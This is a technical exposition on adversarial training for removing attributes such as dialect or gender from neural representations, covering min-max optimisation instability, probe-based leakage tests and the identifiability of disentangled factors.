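Later theory helps explain why standard optimisers struggle. Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, follows a running average of past gradients, and a setting β, 0.9 by default, controls how much of the old average it keeps. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that Adam always diverges on games like xy. In games that have a stable equilibrium but rotate strongly, the largest stable learning rate is roughly proportional to (1 − β)/(1 + β), so the default β allows a learning rate only about a nineteenth as large as β = 0 would. In ordinary minimisation, a larger β instead allows larger steps.

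The proofs assume exact gradients, but the pattern also appeared in training with random batches. When Feng and colleagues trained image generators on two datasets, lower values of β led to smaller gradients and better image scores. The pattern also fits Acuna and colleagues' digit experiments, where Adam was the least stable of the common optimisers and diverged at learning rates above 0.001. Even so, *Domain-Adversarial Neural Network and Explainable AI for Reducing Tissue-of-Origin Signal* (2025), which applies the method to cancer data, replaced the original gradient descent with a variant of Adam for every component.

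Another approach is to add friction, a force that opposes the current movement of the parameters. Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026) do this in *Controlled-Minimax* by modelling training as a physical system. They prove that, with enough damping, the speed of the updates decays exponentially near an equilibrium. But the parameters can stop moving before they reach it. For example, applying their equation to xy with a damping of 3, starting from (1, 0) at the speed of ordinary gradient steps, brings the parameters to rest at (0.9, 0.3), almost as far from the equilibrium as they began. In their experiments, the method did spiral into the equilibrium of a two-parameter game, which this theorem does not guarantee.

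### Strong, weak and misled adversaries

Besides rotation, another problem is the adversary's gradient, which the encoder learns from and which can be too small or point in an unhelpful direction.

Let q be the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct dialect, computed from a score that rises with its confidence in that dialect. When the encoder maximises the adversary's loss, −ln q, the gradient pushes this score down with a strength of 1 − q. The gradient therefore almost vanishes when the dialect is easiest to recover. If the adversary is 99.9% sure of the correct dialect, for example, the strength is only 0.001.

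One remedy is to train the encoder towards the opposite label by minimising −ln(1 − q). The push is then q, or 0.999 in this case. This resembles the "non-saturating" loss for generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for its stronger gradients early in training. Kim and Mnih's total-correlation penalty avoids the problem by averaging the score itself, so its gradient with respect to the score is always 1. Brakel and Bengio did not need a correction, possibly because real and shuffled codes are already similar early in training, whereas an untrained image generator's output looks nothing like the training data.

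If the adversary is too weak to detect a dependence, the encoder receives no gradient to remove it. When De Plaen and colleagues gave each predictor only 4 hidden units, the encoder's components ended with a distance correlation of 0.035, compared with 0.015 when each predictor had 128.

The encoder can also mislead a capable adversary by reversing a component's sign, as in the earlier example, which swaps the classes but leaves the information intact. Such swaps can repeat indefinitely. Suppose the code has one component, equal to w for posts in dialect A and −w for posts in dialect B. The adversary multiplies it by u to get its score for dialect A, so its score for the correct dialect is always uw. Near zero, its loss is approximately

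0.693 − uw/2.

The adversary increases uw and the encoder decreases it, which is the game xy again, apart from the factor of ½. While u is positive, the encoder lowers w past zero, which swaps the classes. The adversary adapts by making u negative, and the encoder then raises w. The dialect is perfectly recoverable except when w is zero.

A maximum-entropy target removes the encoder's incentive to swap the classes. The encoder minimises −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = ½, where the adversary assigns both classes equal probability rather than favouring the wrong one. This loss is the same at q = 0.9 as at q = 0.1, so swapping the classes doesn't lower it. Its gradient with respect to the score is q − ½.

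| Adversary's probability for the correct dialect | Maximise its loss | Train towards the opposite label | Maximum-entropy target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.499 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

A positive number means that training lowers the score. Only the maximum-entropy target stops lowering the score at 0.5 and raises it below that. With this target, w in the example shrinks towards zero without changing sign. The target also gives a strong gradient when the adversary is confident. Xia and colleagues' penalty on dialect in the hate-speech classifier worked on this principle.

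### Standardised outputs

Shrinking w can also hide information from the adversary without removing it. At w = 0.01, the adversary may assign the two dialects almost equal probabilities, but the component is still 0.01 for one dialect and −0.01 for the other, so a probe could recover the dialect by rescaling it. Standardising each component before passing it to the adversary prevents this, because the encoder can then make those probabilities equal only by changing what the component encodes.

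Brakel and Bengio normalised the decoder's input as well as the discriminator's, because some models otherwise got stuck in degenerate solutions. De Plaen and colleagues found that standardising the input to their predictors made training converge slightly faster.

### Extra adversary steps and gradient penalties

More adversary training can turn the game back into ordinary minimisation. Suppose large values of y carry a cost, so the objective is

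xy − (c/2)y².

For any fixed x, the adversary's best response is y = x/c, which gives x²/(2c). If the adversary reaches this response before each encoder step, the encoder is just minimising a loss whose lowest point is x = 0. When the objective is just xy, the adversary has no best response, because a larger y is always better when x is positive, and extra adversary steps only make the swings larger.

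De Plaen and colleagues used 16 adversary steps per encoder step in their convergence test, but only 4 on ImageNet and 1 on Clevr-4. These experiments also differed in other ways, so they do not show how much the extra steps helped. Each adversary step needs a fresh batch of codes, so a ratio of 16 means encoding 17 batches for every encoder update. More generally, *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (2025) proves that methods that treat the two sides differently can converge faster than any symmetric method that uses only gradients, including those with momentum or extrapolation. But its algorithm uses negative or complex step sizes rather than extra adversary steps.

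A gradient penalty can supply the missing term in y. It penalises how steeply the adversary's output changes with its input. A linear adversary's slope is its parameter y, so penalising the squared slope adds −(c/2)y². With c = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, even simultaneous steps then spiral inwards, and the distance to the equilibrium falls by about 40% in 100 steps.

This argument does not cover every gradient penalty. An adversary that estimates the Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, must keep its slope at most 1. The usual penalty pushes the slope towards 1 instead of 0, which in the small game would push y away from its equilibrium value. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) stresses that such a penalty is there primarily to enforce the limit on the slope, not to stabilise training. Brakel and Bengio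 tried a Wasserstein version with a gradient penalty on linear mixtures, and the losses of both this version and the standard one tracked the quality of the separation.

### Penalty schedules, restarts and ensembles

Raising the penalty weight gradually, as Ganin and colleagues did, delays the instability. If the encoder's gradient in xy has weight λ, the squared distance grows by a factor of about 1 + λμ² per step, averaged over a rotation. With μ = 0.1, the growth is 0.01% per step at λ = 0.01, compared with 1% at λ = 1. This gives the adversary time to learn before its gradient strongly affects the encoder, but the full rotation returns once λ reaches 1.

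Restarting the adversary at suitable intervals can stop the rotation. Resetting y to zero after every ten simultaneous steps, again with μ = 0.1, shrinks x to 57% of its previous value each time. Resetting it after every 31 steps multiplies x by −1.17 each time, because the parameters have gone halfway round, which corresponds to swapped classes. A real adversary also has to be trained from scratch after each restart, so frequent restarts can leave it too weak to be useful.

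An ensemble of adversaries can detect more kinds of dependence than a single adversary, and the encoder has to defeat all of them with the same code. But an ensemble does not by itself make training stable. If the adversaries all learn the same pattern, their combined gradient rotates just as a single adversary's would. Elazar and Goldberg tried ensembles on their tweet encoders, and a probe could still recover some of the attribute they were trying to remove.

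### Proofs and reported convergence

De Plaen and colleagues describe the earlier shuffling method as unstable and write that theirs "systematically converges". The prediction error in their method did reach its ideal value of 1 on TinyImageNet. But their theorem assumes optimally trained adversaries of unlimited capacity, whereas the predictors they used had one hidden layer of 32 units by default. They also seem to have trained the encoder on the dependence penalty alone, with no competing task, so the test was easier than most applications.

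*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) comes closer to a guarantee for gradient training itself. It proves that alternating gradient steps reach a global equilibrium with high probability when both players are sufficiently wide two-layer networks. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples with 1,000 inputs each would need about a billion hidden units. The game must also be convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, with a bilinear link between them. The paper names domain-invariant learning as an application, but a game in which the adversary takes the encoder's output as its input does not obviously satisfy this condition.

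The guarantees of Acuna and colleagues do not require a particular width, but they apply only near an equilibrium that training may never approach. Such an equilibrium can also leave the attribute in the representation. In the earlier example, where the dialect depended on whether two components had the same sign, a linear adversary can only guess. The encoder then receives no gradient from it, and neither can improve by changing its own parameters slightly. The game has converged, but a nonlinear probe can still recover the dialect.

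## Information that survives adversarial training

An adversary may do no better than guessing even when the representation still contains information about the attribute. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg therefore tested adversarially trained encoders with new probes, which recovered some information about the attribute in every task.

### The tweet experiments

Elazar and Goldberg used two collections of tweets. The first had dialect labels, and they kept only tweets whose label had a confidence above 80%. The second came from 436 users whose gender and age group (18–34, or 35 and over) annotators had worked out from LinkedIn profiles. Each collection supplied at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing. As before, the tasks were predicting sentiment and detecting mentions on balanced data.

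The encoder was a recurrent network with 300 units, and the task classifier and the adversary each had one hidden layer of 300 units. Elazar and Goldberg trained all three together with gradient reversal, then froze the encoder and trained a probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. For sentiment and dialect, the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0%, but the probe's was 56.0%. The sampling error with 10,000 test tweets is about half a percentage point, which is too small to explain the probe's result.

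| Task and attribute | Encoder trained to predict the attribute | Probe, no adversary | Probe, after adversarial training | Task accuracy without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, dialect | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, dialect | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

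The adversary's accuracy was close to 50% in all four cases, but the effect of the training varied widely. Training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing for dialect in the sentiment task, but less than a fifth for gender.

Overfitting does not explain the gap. If the encoder had removed the information only from the tweets it trained on, a probe should fail on those tweets. Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the rest, and accuracy ranged from 58.1% for gender to 64.3% for dialect in the mention task. On tweets not used to train the sentiment encoder, a probe predicted dialect with 59.7% accuracy, so the original test had understated the leakage.

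Even an average accuracy of 56% can be harmful, because the probes are much more accurate on some tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times. At least nine of the ten probes agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of these, or 82%. Weak evidence also accumulates when one person writes many posts. If a probe is right about each post 56% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 posts is right about 89% of the time.

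Rare words may be one source of the leakage. Tweets that the probes classified consistently contained less frequent words than tweets on which the probes disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words receive too few updates during training to lose their association with one group.

### Why the adversary misses what a probe finds

The probe had the same architecture and data as the adversary, so neither can explain its higher accuracy. The main remaining difference is that the encoder was frozen while the probe trained, but during adversarial training it was repeatedly updated to reduce the current adversary's accuracy. The encoder can do this by changing how the information is represented, without removing it.

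Suppose a code has two components and places posts in dialect A one unit along some direction and posts in dialect B one unit the opposite way. At each step, a linear adversary moves its own direction a tenth of the way towards the one that currently separates the dialects. If the encoder rotates the code by about 26 degrees per step, the adversary's direction eventually stays at right angles to the correct one. Its accuracy is then 50%, although a probe trained on the code at any one step could separate the dialects perfectly. The class swapping in the previous section is a more abrupt version of the same process.

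In the earlier cross-entropy formula, the adversary's shortfall hides the remaining information. A probe reduces this shortfall because it can train until it stops improving. This explanation fits the tweet results, but Elazar and Goldberg did not track how the encoding of dialect changed during training, so other explanations are possible.

### Larger and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to close the gap with wider adversaries, larger penalty weights and several adversaries at once. The table shows the accuracy of a probe that always had 300 hidden units.

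| Adversary | Dialect (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One, 300 units | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| One, 500 units | 56.7% | 58.1% | 54.3% |
| One, 8,000 units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| One, 300 units, λ = 1.5 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Five, 300 units each | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

A wider adversary helped remove some attributes but not others. With an 8,000-unit adversary, the probe predicted age slightly better than it did with no adversary. Using five adversaries helped in all three cases, but using two left more information about dialect than using one, and with ten the encoder could not learn the task. Raising λ to 5 also kept the encoder from learning the sentiment task, and accuracy fell to 50%.

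Restarting the adversary at regular intervals can stop the rotation in the game xy, but it brought no further improvement here. Adding hidden layers or giving the adversary a head start did not help further either. Because the table gives a single figure for each setting, differences of a point or two may also be due to random initial weights.

When dialect was correlated with sentiment, wider adversaries increased leakage. A probe's accuracy was 60.6% with the standard adversary and between 63.8% and 69.4% with wider ones. Using five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy to 58.6%.

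### An attribute the task does not need

Removing an attribute from real text can conflict with the task, because a word may reveal both sentiment and dialect. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tests adversarial training on an artificial task that avoids this conflict. The network reads two strings of the letters a and b and decides whether they start with the same letter. The attribute to remove is whether a string also contains the letter c, which never comes first.

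They inserted c in four ways. In the "noise" data, a random half of the strings contained c. In the "uncorrelated" data, c appeared in the first string of a pair whenever that string began with a. In the "partial" data, c appeared in every string that began with a. In the "full" data, both strings contained c exactly when their first letters matched, so detecting c was enough to solve the task. They tested each encoder with a new probe on separate strings, a random half of which contained c.

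| Penalty weight λ | Noise | Uncorrelated | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adversary) | 90.3% | 93.6% | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 93.4% |
| 1 | 94.5% | 74.1% | 68.8% | 92.6% |
| 1.5 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 82.3% | 97.6% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 100.0% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| 3 | 94.6% | 99.8% | 79.7% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 86.6% | 100.0% | 98.7% |

No penalty weight suppressed the noise attribute c, and the probe was always more accurate than it had been without an adversary. The task did not require c, which was unrelated to the answer, and task accuracy stayed at or near 100%. A trade-off between the task and removal therefore cannot explain the failure, which must come from the training game between the encoder and the adversary. The probe may have become more accurate because the adversary's gradient kept changing how the encoder responded to c instead of making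 the encoder ignore it.

The adversary's own accuracy on the noise data was between 38.9% and 49.4%. Reversing the answers of the adversary with the lowest accuracy would have made them right 61% of the time, so the lowest figure does not indicate the most complete removal.

Ravichander and colleagues also kept the probe fixed and varied the adversary from 100 to 10,000 units, with one or two layers. Some sizes reduced the leakage, but the best size depended on the dataset. This agrees with the tweet results and means that a designer cannot choose a safe size in advance.

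### When keeping the attribute improves the objective

Better optimisation would not help if the objective itself favoured an encoder that uses the unwanted attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the objective can favour such an encoder even when the task can be solved perfectly without the attribute.

Suppose each post has a topic feature whose sign gives the topic and a dialect feature whose sign gives the dialect. The encoder combines them into a single number. A clean encoder outputs the topic feature alone. A mixed encoder outputs 0.9 times the topic feature plus 0.44 times the dialect feature. The squares of its weights sum to about 1, as the clean encoder's do, so it gains no advantage from larger weights. The table shows posts with a positive topic feature, and posts with a negative one are the same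 with every sign reversed.

| Share of posts | Topic feature | Dialect feature | Clean code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| 40% | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.14 |
| 20% | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2.26 |

The sign of each code always matches the topic. The theorem assumes max-margin training, which maximizes the smallest distance from the decision boundary. That distance is 1 for the clean code and 1.34 for the mixed one, so training the task classifier favors the mixed code. A linear adversary that predicts dialect from the sign of the code is right 80% of the time in both cases, so its accuracy cannot show which encoder uses the dialect feature.

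The combined objective can also be higher for the mixed code. The objective equals the task classifier's smallest margin minus the adversary's smallest margin, where a margin is negative if the prediction is wrong. If the adversary multiplies the code by β, the adversary's worst errors are on the posts in the last row. The objective is then 1 + 3β for the clean encoder and 1.34 + 2.26β for the mixed one. At β = 0.3 these are 1.90 and 2.02, so training moves away from the clean solution. The mixed encoder scores higher than the clean one for any positive β below about 0.46, and an encoder that adds a smaller amount of the dialect feature scores higher for any β below 1.

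The proof needs several assumptions:

- The topic and dialect features are already in separate components, and only a linear layer after them can change.
- Each feature is sufficient to predict its own label perfectly.
- The task classifier and the adversary are both linear and use max-margin training.
- On the posts closest to the clean classifier's boundary, the dialect feature also predicts the topic.
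- For the result about the combined objective, the two labels must agree on those posts, and the dialect feature must help the task classifier there more than it helps the adversary on its own hardest posts.

The result depends heavily on the adversary being linear. In the example, a nonlinear adversary could still do no better than 80% on the clean code, because a value of 3 is more often dialect A than B. It could reach 100% on the mixed code, where each value belongs to only one dialect, so it would penalise the mixed encoder much more. The theorem does not cover the tweet experiments, because their adversaries had a hidden layer.

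Kumar and colleagues also define success differently, as making no use of the dialect feature. Their clean encoder meets this definition, although dialect can still be predicted from its output because topic alone predicts dialect 80% of the time. Guardedness would also require removing the part of the topic information that correlates with dialect.

They then tested adversarial training without these restrictions by training the language model RoBERTa with ordinary cross-entropy. They scored each classifier on cases where the usual association between the label and the attribute is reversed. If a clean classifier is right in 80% of these cases and the tested one in 60%, the score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. On a dataset where negation words often signal a contradiction between two sentences, adversarial training reduced the score but left it well above zero. On two sets of tweets, with gender and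 race as the attributes, it did not significantly reduce the score.

Another test started with classifiers that did not use the attribute, but they used it after adversarial training. On the negation data, the adversary may not have been responsible, because ordinary training on the same correlated data also produces this reliance. The evidence is stronger for artificial text in which sentence length was the unwanted attribute. When 10% or 30% of the labels were wrong, ordinary training kept the score at zero and adversarial training raised it. With no wrong labels, both methods scored zero, so adversarial training does not always cause the failure. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced the reliance.

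### Age prediction from gene activity

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity. An adversary tried to predict the animal's sex, the tissue, the measurement platform and the source dataset from the network's representation. Each training step updated the adversary five times and gave the encoder two adversarial updates, so that the adversary could keep up with the encoder.

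During training, the adversary's predictions became less correlated with the true attributes. A logistic regression probe trained afterwards still recovered all four attributes better than the same probe trained on randomly shuffled labels. Its accuracy mostly fell as the penalty weight rose, though not steadily. The adversary had several layers and could already represent the linear rule that the probe found, so more capacity would not by itself have solved the problem.

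Paul and colleagues suggest that removal conflicted with age prediction because some attributes are related to age. That could explain why the encoder kept the information, but not why the adversary seemed to stop detecting it. The choice of saved model may also have contributed, because Paul and colleagues kept the version with the lowest age-prediction error, which was not necessarily the one from which the adversary had removed the most information.

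### Testing with fresh probes

These results suggest testing the exact version of the encoder that will be deployed, with its weights frozen, and training each probe from new random weights until its error on separate validation data stops falling.

Leakage should be tested with several kinds of probe, because they detect different patterns. A linear probe takes little compute and can reveal obvious leakage, as it did with the mice, but it misses a dialect that depends on whether two components have the same sign. Networks of different widths and depths can detect such combinations, and a nearest-neighbour classifier can detect local clusters. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes with more capacity were not necessarily more accurate. The reported result should come from the strongest probe, chosen on validation data and measured once on a separate test set. The components should be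 standardised before probing, as they are for an adversary.

The probe's test examples should be new to both the probe and the encoder. If one person wrote many of the texts, they should all be in the same split. Otherwise a probe can appear to predict gender when it has only learned to recognise individual authors. For probes of grammatical properties such as tense, Ravichander and colleagues similarly kept the words that determined the answer from appearing in both training and test sentences.

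Accuracy needs to be compared with that of always guessing the most common class. On the "uncorrelated" strings above, the adversary was right about 71% of the time, but this doesn't show that it detected c. Only about a quarter of those strings contained c, so always answering "no" would have been right 74.3% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class, avoids this problem, and shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do by chance.

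Comparing a probe's accuracy with even a correct baseline can miss information. Suppose an attribute occurs in 5% of cases when some component is negative and in 15% when it is positive, with both signs equally common. The best guess is always "no", so the best probe has the same accuracy as the baseline, 90%. Yet the component carries 0.02 bits of information about the attribute, which would show up in the probe's cross-entropy on held-out data.

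If the attribute is correlated with the task label, a second test set can show how much of the leakage goes beyond that label. For their unbalanced tweets, Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the probe on balanced data, so it could not succeed just by predicting sentiment. Accuracy on the original data still matters for privacy, because an attacker can also use the correlation.

Probes can reach the same final accuracy on two representations but need different amounts of data to get there. Ravichander and colleagues cite Voita and Titov (2020), who measure this ease of extraction by description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The sender transmits a first block of labels uncompressed, trains a probe on them, uses its predicted probabilities to compress the next block, and repeats. A label to which the probe gave probability q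 takes −log₂ q bits.

For 10,000 balanced labels, sending everything without a probe costs 10,000 bits. Suppose the blocks end at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels, and two representations eventually allow 80% accuracy, or 0.72 bits per label. If a probe reaches this level after 100 examples, the total is

100 + 900 · 0.72 + 9,000 · 0.72 = 7,228 bits.

If it has learned nothing after 100 examples and still needs 0.95 bits per label after 1,000, the total is

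100 + 900 · 1 + 9,000 · 0.95 = 9,550 bits.

Adversarial training may have made the attribute harder to extract in the second case, but an attacker with enough labelled examples could recover just as much.

### What a failed probe does not prove

A successful probe shows that the attribute is present, but not that the network uses it. Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still predicted tense with 82.8% accuracy from an encoder that averages its recurrent states, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. Kumar and colleagues therefore object to treating a successful probe as proof that removal has failed. Their objection is reasonable when the concern is how one classifier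 makes its decisions, but anyone who receives the vectors can train a new classifier to predict the attribute from them.

A failed probe does not prove that the information is gone. With 10,000 balanced test cases, an observed accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 51%. More importantly, a different probe or more training data might succeed. Suppose a code has 30 components, each 1 or −1, and dialect A corresponds to an even number of −1s. All 30 components together determine the dialect, but if the signs are otherwise random, any 29 of them reveal nothing about it. Linear probes do no better than chance on this code, and ordinary neural networks have great difficulty learning such a rule from examples.

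An encoder trained only on topics is unlikely to produce a code like this, but adversarial training makes the concern more serious because it rewards the encoder for storing information in forms that a neural network is slow to learn. Probes can reveal such information only if they learn something the adversary did not, so failed probes cannot establish nonlinear guardedness, however many are tried.

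## Whether independence identifies the true factors

The failures so far came from adversaries that failed to detect a dependence. But even if the components are fully independent and the decoder reconstructs every input perfectly, the components can differ from the factors that generated the data, such as the position and size of an object in a picture. The factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them up to harmless changes, such as reordering or rescaling them.

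### Independent components that mix the factors

Suppose position s₁ and scale s₂ are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2,

which are again independent standard Gaussians. But each now depends equally on position and scale. A discriminator cannot tell this code from a shuffled copy, and a decoder can simply undo the rotation, so neither part of the objective favours the true factors over the mixture.

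Most other distributions do not have this symmetry. If both factors are uniform on the same interval, their joint distribution fills a square, and the rotation stands that square on a corner. When z₁ is near its maximum, z₂ must then be near the middle of its range, and a discriminator can detect this dependence. Comon proved in 1994 that independence identifies the sources in a linear mixture, up to order and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian. A method based on independence can therefore recover voices from linear mixtures.

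A nonlinear encoder can produce independent components from almost any data. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in 1999 with a construction due to Darmois. For two observed variables x₁ and x₂ with a joint density, it has two steps:

1. Let z₁ be the probability that the first variable is at most x₁. This is the rank of x₁ on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is uniform.
2. Let z₂ be the rank of x₂ among only those cases that have the same x₁. This is uniform for every value of x₁, so it is independent of z₁.

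Each further variable is replaced by its rank among cases with the same values for all earlier variables. The components determine the original data, so a decoder can reconstruct it. But if two microphones record two people speaking, the first component is a rescaled version of the first recording, which still contains both voices.

The result also depends on which variable comes first. Suppose x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are independent standard Gaussians. After the ranks are converted back to Gaussian values, starting with x₁ gives the components s₁ and s₂, while starting with x₂ gives 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂ and 0.6s₁ − 0.8s₂. The components are independent in both cases, but only starting with x₁ separates the sources.

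Independence doesn't determine the number of factors either. Suppose an object has 16 equally likely orientations. Writing the orientation as a four-digit binary number turns one factor into four independent fair bits. There are 16! ways to assign the numbers to the orientations, which give about 54 billion different codes if we ignore the order of the bits and swaps of 0 and 1 within a bit. All of them have zero total correlation. In Schmidhuber's experiments with 16 patterns, any of these codes would have counted as a success.

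### The impossibility theorem

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) turned this kind of example into a general theorem. If s is a vector of two or more independent factors that has a probability density, then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(s) has exactly the same distribution as s, but changing any single factor changes every component of f(s), except possibly at a negligible set of points.

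The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its rank between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each rank by the standard Gaussian value with that rank.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first.

Rotation preserves the Gaussian distribution, so the last step returns the original distribution of the factors. For two uniform factors and a rotation by 45 degrees, the point (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0, 1) after the second step, (−0.71, 0.71) after the rotation and (0.24, 0.76) after the last step. If the first factor rises to 0.84 and the second stays the same, the result is (0.50, 0.92), so changing one factor has changed both components.

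If a function g generates images from s, another function can generate exactly the same images from f(s) by first undoing f and then applying g. An algorithm given only the images therefore cannot determine whether s or f(s) contains the true factors. A code that separates the factors in one mixes those in the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the problem remains even with infinitely many images.

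The theorem applies to every unsupervised method, with or without an adversary, but it concerns arbitrary data. Real images may have structure that makes some solutions easier for a network to learn, and those may be the right ones. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a successful method needs built-in preferences that match the data. The proof also requires independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones (*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2020).

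### An experiment with 12,600 models

To find out whether existing methods have such preferences, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on seven image datasets. They trained each kind on each dataset with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same architecture and ten components. Of the six methods, only FactorVAE, Kim and Mnih's total-correlation method, used an adversary.

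On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. No method was consistently best.

Reconstruction error, estimated total correlation and other measures that need no labels did not reliably predict the disentanglement score, so they could not reliably identify the good runs. Locatello and colleagues also chose settings on one dataset with labels and used them on another. The resulting model was at least as good as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials when both datasets used the same disentanglement score, and in 54.9% when the score changed too.

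A variational autoencoder adds noise to its code during training, but users normally take the mean without the noise. In the same experiment, stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the noisy codes but raised that of the means. The one exception was a method that directly penalises correlations between the means. Locatello and colleagues calculated total correlation by fitting a Gaussian, so these figures measure only linear dependence.

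Components that the encoder hardly uses may explain part of this gap. If two components have the same mean for each input, either 0.01 or −0.01, and independent noise with variance 1, their means have a correlation of 1 but their noisy values have a correlation of about 0.0001. An adversary that receives the noisy values therefore has almost no dependence to detect.

Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because few of their models separated the factors well.

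### Correlated factors

Everything so far assumed that the true factors are independent. If they are correlated, an independence penalty actively discourages the right answer. Suppose size and brightness are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8. A code with size in one component and brightness in the other has a total correlation of 0.51 nats, as calculated earlier. Replacing brightness by

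(brightness − 0.8 · size)/0.6

makes the components independent without losing information. If reconstruction is equally good, any positive penalty weight therefore favours this code, whose second component is the part of brightness that size does not predict. The earlier finding that models trained on correlated factors stay entangled is what one would expect from such an objective.

Wang and Yao (2024), in *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, try to settle the question by distinguishing two levels. Basic factors such as colour and shape should be independent, while concepts built from them, such as "apple", may depend on one another. They added a total-correlation penalty to a generative adversarial network and tested it on the flat shapes that Kim and Mnih used. Their method scored 0.48 on a measure of how much better the best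 component predicts a factor than the second-best does, compared with 0.41 for the strongest earlier method.

But the factors in that dataset vary independently by design, so the test cannot support the claim about basic factors in general. Even if colour and shape are basic factors, they are correlated in ordinary photographs, where long curved fruit is usually yellow.

### Autoencoders that receive the attribute separately

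Labels rule out many of the wrong solutions. Suppose a dataset of faces has a label for one attribute, such as whether the person wears glasses. An autoencoder can then divide its work into an attribute a, which the decoder receives directly, and a code z for everything else:

z = E(x) and x̂ = D(z, a).

The adversary is meant to keep a out of z. If it succeeds, the decoder has to use the supplied label to reconstruct the glasses, and changing the label should add or remove them. Without an adversary, z can describe the whole image, and the decoder learns to ignore the label.

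Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, applied an adversary to images instead of codes. Their encoder produces an identity code and a residual code for everything else, such as pose and lighting. The decoder must reconstruct each image from its residual code and the identity code of any image of the same person or object. The decoder also combines the residual code of one image with the identity code of another, and the adversary checks whether the result looks like a real image of the second image's person or object.

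They then trained a new classifier on each code to predict identity, or a related label such as the type of toy. The table shows these classifiers' error rates on test images.

| Dataset | Identity code | Code for the rest | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animated characters | 5.2% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| Photographed toys | 13.5% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| Faces | 0.08% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

This is much less leakage than Elazar and Goldberg found in tweets. The adversary may not be the only reason, because the code for the rest belonged to a variational autoencoder, whose own penalty limits how much information the code can hold. Mathieu and colleagues also used only one kind of probe, with 256 hidden units.

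Fader Networks, which Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, introduced for editing photographs, place the adversary on the code itself. For a two-valued attribute, the encoder and decoder minimise

reconstruction error − λ · ln P(1 − a | z),

where P is the adversary's estimate. This trains the encoder towards the opposite label, which gives a strong gradient but, as explained earlier, can also reward swapping the two classes. The weight λ rose from 0 to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 steps. Without this gradual increase, the adversary disturbed the encoder too much even when λ was small. Randomly switching off 30% of the adversary's units also helped considerably.

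Human raters compared the edited faces with those of an earlier method, IcGAN. They judged whether each image was a real photograph and, separately, whether the person had an open mouth, a smile or glasses.

| Images | Mouth | Smile | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged real: original photographs | 92.6% | 87.0% | 88.6% |
| Judged real: edited by Fader Networks | 79.0% | 31.4% | 45.3% |
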